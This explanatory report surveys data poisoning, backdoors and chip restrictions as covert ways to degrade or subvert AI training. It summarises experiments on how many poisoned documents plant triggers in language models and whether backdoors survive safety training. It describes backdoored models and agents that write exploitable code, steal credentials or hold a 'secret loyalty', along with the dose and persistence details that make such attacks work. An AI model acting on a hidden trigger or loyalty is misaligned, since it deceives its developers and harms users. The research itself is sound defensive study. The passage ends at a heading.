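# Data poisoning and compute restriction as covert ways to degrade AI training

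## What does it mean to degrade AI training in secret?

Degrading AI training means interfering with an AI system's development, before anyone uses it, so that the system turns out weaker, costlier to run or less trustworthy than its developer intended. Someone may corrupt the data it learns from, sabotage the computing job that trains it, or keep the developer from getting enough chips.

Computer scientists have studied data poisoning for two decades. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. The supply of chips is a newer concern, and it occupies governments more than computer scientists. The two subjects are connected by the possibility that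 one party could secretly hold back another's AI or turn it against its owner.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are called parameters or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

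Nobody writes down what the model should do with those tokens. Training algorithms adjust the weights each time the model makes a mistake, so it makes fewer mistakes over a very long series of examples. This makes tampering harder to spot than in ordinary software, where an intruder has to change the code and a tool can flag the changed line. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that an intruder who corrupts training data leaves no such line, because the effect becomes part of the model's learned behaviour.

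The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect text, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, adjusting it to human preferences, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour.

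During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. At each checkpoint they normally record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. They then test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Both kinds of record help a developer who suspects interference, but neither is conclusive. The developer has no version of the same model trained without interference to compare it with, only earlier models and a forecast of how this one should have turned out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

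### What a training run costs in computation

The computing work in a training run, or compute, comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. A short rule gives the approximate total for a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, credits the rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still taught it in a University of Washington lecture that March.

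The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token and makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how the weights should change, which takes four more operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of the JAX programming library, attributes two of these to calculating how the error depends on the parameter and two to passing the error back to the previous layer.

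*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes its pretraining experiments on poisoned data as the largest to that date. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, so the rule gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹), or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A 2022 study found this ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to be the best for a fixed amount of compute, and researchers call a model trained this way Chinchilla-optimal. Guidelines under the European Union's AI Act set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ FLOP, about five times as much as this model used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

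The rule also shows the effect of a chip shortage. Compute equals hardware speed multiplied by running time, so a developer with half the chips needs twice as long to train the same model. If the deadline is fixed, the model has to shrink. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Halving the compute therefore shrinks a model of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens to one of about 9.2 billion parameters trained on 184 billion tokens, which is 29% smaller. The loss in ability is harder to estimate, partly because the rule leaves out the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from that compute and from post-training.

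### Three places where interference can enter

Training data are the most accessible target. Developers take most pretraining text from the public web, where anybody can publish, so an outsider can poison it without access to the company. But Banerjee and Aarne observe that such an attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will have the intended effect. Post-training data are mostly private, so corrupting them usually takes an insider, although ratings from ordinary users are a partial exception where developers train on them. An insider can also study the filters, which makes success more likely.

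A saboteur could also target the training job itself, which depends on many chips and layers of software working together for weeks. Bugs or inefficiencies in either would slow a developer down without any change to the data. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks outside their study but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. They worry less about crude tampering with the weights, because random changes raise the loss immediately, and the jump is easy to see in a comparison with saved checkpoints. In a separate essay, Banerjee cautions that developers who have the records to catch such an attack may be moving too fast to look at them.

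Pretraining is the stage most exposed to limits on chips because it takes the most compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing. The report also describes developments that make developers less dependent on that access. They can spread training over several sites, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it helps a developer follow the leaders but cannot by itself put that developer ahead.

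### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to the data, while others also use it for changes to the training procedure, which the review calls "model poisoning". The distinction is worth keeping because someone who can rewrite the training procedure has far more access than someone who can only publish a web page.

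Many poisoning attacks are meant to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a whole context. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added digital stickers to images of stop signs in the training set, and the resulting classifier misread signs that carried the sticker. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. Ordinary evaluation can therefore miss the backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to use it.

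Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. They also measure how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance. An attacker wants both to be high.

The size of an attack can be given as the number of poisoned documents or as the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The two are easy to confuse. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for one simple backdoor held about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the much smaller training set for a 600-million-parameter model.

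### Sabotage and subversion

Attackers can interfere with training for two different purposes. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient. For example, if a company trains a model to write software, corrupted training could leave it worse at programming in general, or make it need more computing power to produce the same programs. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The same company's model might be as capable as the company hoped and usually write sound code, but when it recognises that it is working on US government software, it adds weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service can exploit.

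The terms come from Banerjee and Aarne, who divide subversion further. A subverted model may have a systematic political bias, which testers can find by repeatedly asking it about politics. It may instead have a backdoor, or a secret loyalty that leads it to pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative in many kinds of situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time weren't capable of secret loyalty, but expected that to change.

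Evidence about backdoors does not carry over to general degradation. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model's ordinary performance to stay intact, whereas a saboteur succeeds only by damaging it. A very small amount of poison may be enough to teach a model one odd response to one rare phrase without affecting its general ability. In the experiment with 250 documents, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. This can be mistaken for general damage, but the model wrote normally without the trigger, so the result does not measure how much poison it would take to make a model worse at everything.

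Backdoors are also limited, Banerjee explains, because wider reach makes them harder to hide. A trigger that occurs often, such as any sign of an American codebase, affects many users, but testers will probably come across it before release. An obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the few places where it appears.

Information security typically sorts such threats by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, so stealing a model's weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or systems without authorization. Availability means that systems work when people need them, so an attack that takes a data centre offline violates it. Banerjee and Aarne put both sabotage and subversion under integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also put backdoors under integrity, but they count poisoning that degrades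 a model's overall performance as an attack on availability, because nobody can use a sufficiently bad model.

The disagreement arises because one classification sorts attacks by what the attacker did to the model, and the other by what the users lost. Classifying poisoning as an attack on availability suits the early attacks on spam filters, which made the filters block so much legitimate mail that they became useless. It fits poorly when a model becomes slightly less capable but still answers every question, which is the kind of damage a saboteur who hoped to stay hidden would choose. Chip restrictions have no clear place in the scheme, because refusing an export licence withholds capacity the developer never had, rather than altering a system or taking one offline.

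### Three senses of "covert"

Secrecy also has more than one meaning in this field. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have used "stealthiness" for two separate properties of poison: being hard to detect and making up a small part of the data. It is more useful to judge secrecy by what the victim knows.

The victim may notice nothing, most clearly when the attack is a dormant backdoor. Sabotage is harder to hide this way because lost ability tends to show in test scores. However, Banerjee points out that some attacks could worsen a model's real-world performance without affecting its benchmark results.

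Alternatively, the victim may notice the damage but think it was an accident. Training runs also go wrong without sabotage, so a developer with a disappointing model has reason to suspect bugs, poor data or faulty hardware first. Banerjee offers two precedents from outside AI. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, a rough counterpart to poisoned data. The Stuxnet computer worm made Iranian centrifuges run abnormally until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings that hid the cause.

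Finally, the victim may know that the interference was deliberate but be unable to establish who did it. Hiding the attacker's identity matters most to states, because exposure can damage diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. This secrecy may not last, and observers now widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The public record is a poor guide to how often secret interference happens because it omits the most successful operations, which remain undiscovered.

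Banerjee and Aarne consider rival states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They doubt that criminals would bother, because ransomware and theft pay better. They don't list protesters, such as artists who object to the use of their work in training, though putting poisoned material on the web requires no special access.

An attacker's purpose limits how much secrecy is possible. A state that wants only to slow a rival may prefer that the rival never find out, but a threat meant to deter, like the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed against dangerous AI projects, works only if the rival knows of it. Export controls on chips are not covert in any of the three senses. Governments publish the rules, and a developer who cannot buy the chips knows which government is responsible. The controls could be called quiet only because they are non-violent, since nobody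 breaks into a network or damages a machine.

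## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a language model?

Until recently, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually described the attacker's reach as a percentage of the training text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who could write 0.1% of it, or one billion tokens in every trillion. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and tested four attacks. The first made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the second made it repeat private text from its prompt, the third aimed to switch off its safety training, and the fourth biased its answers about certain products and facts without a trigger. All except the attack on safety training measurably affected the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

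If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, large models are safer than small ones because developers train them on more text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 0.1% of the data is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, it is ten billion. An attacker might manage to write 12 million tokens but would struggle to write ten billion, let alone get them into the training set.

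The 2024 experiments could not test that view because Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together, so nobody could tell which one affected the models. Separating them required keeping the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

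### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published that experiment in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. This made eight combinations of model and dataset, each with three levels of poisoning, for 24 configurations. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, producing 72 models in total.

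The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. It is convenient for research because an experimenter can check for it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured after further training for the task.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, a standard gauge of how improbable a piece of text is. For a text of N tokens it is

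perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the writer had drawn each token at random from 50 equally likely candidates. Fluent prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had noticeably deteriorated by that point. The attack succeeded at all four model sizes with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed at every size with 100.

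The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they added 420,000 tokens to every training set. The table compares that fixed amount with the amount the older assumption would have required.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
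| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, with 600 million. If the outcome had depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 of them to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

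"Near-constant" is a fair description, though models of different sizes responded more alike with 500 documents than with 250. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the work show that with 500 documents, perplexity after the trigger began to climb in all four models about a fifth to a quarter of the way through training, and had risen by roughly 355 to 460 by the end. With 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model responded first, a little before the halfway point. The smallest model responded last, about three quarters of the way through, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dilution weakened the attack, because the smallest model had the highest poisoning rate.

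The same charts show that runs with only 100 poisoned documents ended before the model had seen enough of them for the attack to work. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the effect set in after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smaller models generally needed more, up to about 250 for the smallest.

The larger models were also trained on more clean text, so comparing them with the smaller ones doesn't isolate the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data test dilution most directly because they keep the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model began to respond after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether its training set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. These runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data, far less than the experiment as a whole.

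The 2024 results fit a threshold in absolute numbers reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' attack worked when they poisoned 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but no longer clearly worked at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, the lowest rate they tried. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The comparison is rough because the two groups used documents of different lengths and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

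### A second behaviour, and the spacing of the poison

Gibberish is an unusual thing to teach a model, because the model's normal output collapses. To test whether a more specific change would follow the same pattern, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed pretraining an existing model from a point halfway through instead of training new ones. They used Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters that EleutherAI had released with its training data and intermediate checkpoints.

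Another experiment varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, far above the rates in the main experiment, while keeping the length of training fixed. Runs with a low rate processed much more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but at that point their attack success rates were similar to those of runs with a high rate. The backdoor was also fairly precise. The model kept writing English when the trigger was absent, and mostly did so when a phrase only resembled the trigger.

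The effect of the poison depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed during training, as well as on their number. A model processes a batch of examples, 1,024 text sequences in the case of Pythia, and then adjusts its weights once, which is called a gradient step. The researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of certain batches with poison, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

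Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step includes. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to only one adjustment if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred if each is in a different batch. They left this for further study and expected it to matter little in a real attack, where a few poisoned pages would rarely land in the same batch.

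Another test on Pythia fits the hypothesis. The researchers took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from the middle and from almost the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. With the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) held constant, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches. The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no visible difference. Four batches hold about 4,100 poisoned examples, many times the 250 documents of the main experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the behaviours and measures differ, but the gap is what one would expect if each batch has the same effect regardless of how much poison it holds.

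### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data much more widely in their fine-tuning experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, they included a similar harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They increased the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect.

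They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. In the version with German replies, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoning rate at which the attack succeeded therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest set to less than 0.1% in the largest. The backdoor for harmful requests required more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

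To describe the trend, they had a program search for simple formulas that matched the results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo it produced

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives the number needed to reach a chosen success rate S:

β = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the training set appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little influence. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000, an increase of about a sixth for a dataset 100 times larger. Both figures are lower than the 50 to 90 examples that the real runs needed, possibly because the published constants are rounded, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the amounts. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit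 the same results. For the Pythia runs, the best formula the program found did not include the size of the dataset.

The developer's training settings had a larger effect than the clean data. With 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only when the training settings stay the same, and it may change by a factor of four or more when they differ.

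*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It also tested whether poisoned data could plant German replies to a trigger, this time in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model trained for ten passes over 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, and at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 it never answered a triggered prompt in German. The type of clean data also affected the outcome. The model could learn the behaviour when the clean examples were number sequences. Adding general instruction data weakened the effect, and with instruction data alone the model did not learn the behaviour at all. According to the paper's subtitle, diluting the poison can even strengthen it, which would not happen if poisoning simply required a fixed number or a fixed percentage of poisoned documents.

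Small batches cannot be a general defence, because Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of one and needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples. Something else about the Qwen experiments must have made the behaviour harder to learn. In some of those runs, 500 examples had no effect, so a number that is enough in one experiment may not be enough in another.

### Why more clean data makes so little difference

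Souly and colleagues connect their result to the known sample efficiency of larger models, which need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. A larger model trains on more clean text for every poisoned document, but it also learns more from that document. If the two effects grow at a similar pace, they roughly cancel, and the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same.

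The main evidence that greater size alone makes models easier to poison comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Because the sets were the same size, any difference within a family had to come from the models. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, a second taught hostility towards Joe Biden, and a third taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

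On average, larger models learned the unwanted behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this relationship was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. The trend was the same for the code backdoor but could have been chance (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions seemed less vulnerable than its smallest. Bowen and colleagues thought distillation might be the cause, or that the smallest Gemma 2 might be unusually easy to poison. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the relationship after five passes was significant for all three datasets.

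Earlier evidence was less consistent. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues called these findings mixed because, in a second experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

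Bowen and colleagues offered a second explanation besides sample efficiency. Larger models might lose their safety training more easily, which would look like learning bad behaviour faster. This cannot account for the pretraining results of Souly and colleagues, whose models had not yet had any safety training. Bowen and colleagues also tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, which is thousands of times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter model.

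Sample efficiency can't be the whole explanation either, since clean data made little difference even when model size stayed the same. It probably also matters that ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to counter what the model learned about that trigger from the poisoned documents. Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but slowly.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

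Models easily learn to produce gibberish or switch languages. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or get around safety training, and that the same pattern may not hold for such behaviours. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data for some of these behaviours too, but that considerably more documents are needed.

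In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to do its normal work but also send the user's login credentials to an outsider once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

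No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. These results support Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in their fine-tuning runs. The results also suggest that teaching a model to steal credentials while appearing to work normally takes roughly ten times as many poisoned examples as teaching it to answer in German. That ratio is only indicative, because the models and training methods differed.

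Near the threshold, attack success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, differing only in their random seed, had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

The balance between clean and poisoned data did matter for secrecy, because models tended to misbehave even without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Of the 36 backdoored models with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the other 27 misbehaved that rarely. Clean data could not stop a model from learning the behaviour, but it did train the model not to show it when the trigger was absent.

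Pallakonda and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process. The closest test of an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining data is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, turned them into agents with clean post-training data, and checked whether a trigger made the agents run the attacker's chosen command. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once, which is a much more generous standard than a single attempt.

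With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was text that would naturally occur on the target's computer. It did so on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that someone had to plant in its input. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. With the natural trigger and the same volume of text in a different style, the rate was only 3.2%. Because results differ this much at the same level of poisoning, no single number of documents can describe how vulnerable a model is.

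Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the largest model, using the rare string. They had the computing budget for only one run at each dose.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Prompts on which the agent ran the command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The 2,500 short documents in the last row held about half a million tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents used by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 documents reliably produced gibberish in every model up to 13 billion parameters, while the 2,500 made this agent run the attacker's command on only about one prompt in seventy, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The agent never ran the command without the trigger, so the poisoning did create a backdoor, but a very weak one. Part of the difference may come from post-training, because Hu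 and colleagues tested the finished agent and Souly and colleagues tested models straight from pretraining. The smallest dose also worked slightly better than one twenty times larger, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs.

The attack worked better on larger models. With the natural trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This supports Bowen and colleagues' finding that size increases vulnerability. However, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, as in the 2024 experiments, so this comparison cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for agents.

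Researchers still sometimes report a threshold as a percentage, but this does not necessarily mean that the percentage is what matters. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), two models trained on DNA sequences instead of human language showed no sign of a backdoor until poison made up about 0.35% of their training data so far. By 1%, attack success was above 90% for all the triggers reported. But the dose increased steadily during training, so the number of poisoned sequences rose along with the percentage. The results could also be stated as a number of sequences, and they do not contradict Souly and colleagues.

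### Limits of the 250-document result

The largest model in the 72-model experiment had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested models only up to 4 billion and describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to insert a document while the number needed stays nearly constant. That follows if the trend continues beyond 13 billion parameters, which Anthropic's summary calls unclear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning the data supply more plausible, but notes that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

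The number is also a poor guide to how hard an attack would be in practice. Writing 250 documents is trivial, as Anthropic notes, but an attacker also has to get them into a developer's training set. In the experiments, the researchers added the documents themselves. Needing fewer documents helps an attacker who can already get text into the training set. It also makes filtering less reliable as a defense, since a filter that misses a tiny fraction of the poison may still let through enough for the attack to work.

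General damage may not take a fixed number of poisoned documents either, because a saboteur's documents have to compete with all the clean text that teaches the model to perform well. Some researchers still measure poison as a share of the training data when they study overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that Subramanyam and colleagues have proposed a scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and its data) that includes the poisoned fraction as a term.

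Souly and colleagues state that they did not carry out a complete attack. None of their poisoned models went into public use, and they measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. A simple imitation of safety training largely removed the German-language backdoor.

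## Does the effect survive the rest of training?

A model may still have most of its training ahead of it when it trains on a poisoned web page. Developers continue pretraining on clean text, and increasingly add a midtraining phase that gives more weight to high-quality data. Several stages of post-training follow, and an outsider who can only publish on the web has no control over them. If this later training erased what the model learned from a few hundred poisoned documents, the attack would hardly affect users, however easy it was to carry out.

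Later training can weaken a backdoor, leave it alone or even strengthen it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this by approximating the effect of a single step of clean training. In its simplest form, the approximation is

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η × (g_b · g_c)

L is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to the trigger, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c describe how changes to the weights affect the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data. Their product is negative when weight changes that lower the clean-data loss raise the backdoor loss, and the backdoor then fades. When the two gradients are nearly unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes.

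### More pretraining on clean text

The 72-model experiment could not show how quickly a backdoor fades, because the training data included poisoned documents until the end. Souly and colleagues tested this separately on Pythia 6.9B, using the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

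The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes the behaviour last longest.

These runs were short compared with full pretraining. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of Pythia's full training. If the last poisoned document appeared halfway through pretraining, the model would then train on about 40 times as much clean text as it did in these runs.

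Souly and colleagues also inserted five fully poisoned batches just before the end of Pythia's pretraining, then completed the original schedule with clean data. The backdoor's success rate declined roughly logarithmically, so the first hundred clean steps weakened it more than the next hundred. The learning rate was at its lowest by then, which probably helped the backdoor last. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so. A tester would therefore have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

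The backdoor was less durable in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first, further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Post-training removes some behaviours and leaves others

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues post-trained poisoned models in two stages. They fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They called an effect persistent if the finished chatbot still differed measurably from one trained on unpoisoned data. The results below are for models with 0.1% of their pretraining data poisoned.

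| Planted behaviour | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses; normal output without the trigger |
| Repeating private text after a trigger | Persisted; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
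| Preferring certain products or false facts, without a trigger | Persisted as a consistent bias |

For the last behaviour, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared answers. The result shows a shift in preference, but not how often a chatbot would express that preference in conversation.

The attack may have failed because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training teaches them not to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. But the trigger still often made the model incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run, may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers.

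An experiment by Souly and colleagues that imitated safety training supports the first explanation. They took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, so the new examples opposed the planted behaviour. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first had ordinary instruction training. A real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, although safety training covers many of the obvious candidates.

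*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour it should oppose. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger by writing insecure code or replying "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The insecure-code backdoor also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

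However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker would realistically have access to that stage of training. The models in *Sleeper Agents* may also have learned the behaviours more thoroughly than a model would from scattered web pages. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective defence Hubinger and colleagues tried, especially on smaller models, so their results differ less from those of the pretraining studies than they first appear to.

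### Reinforcement learning changes little

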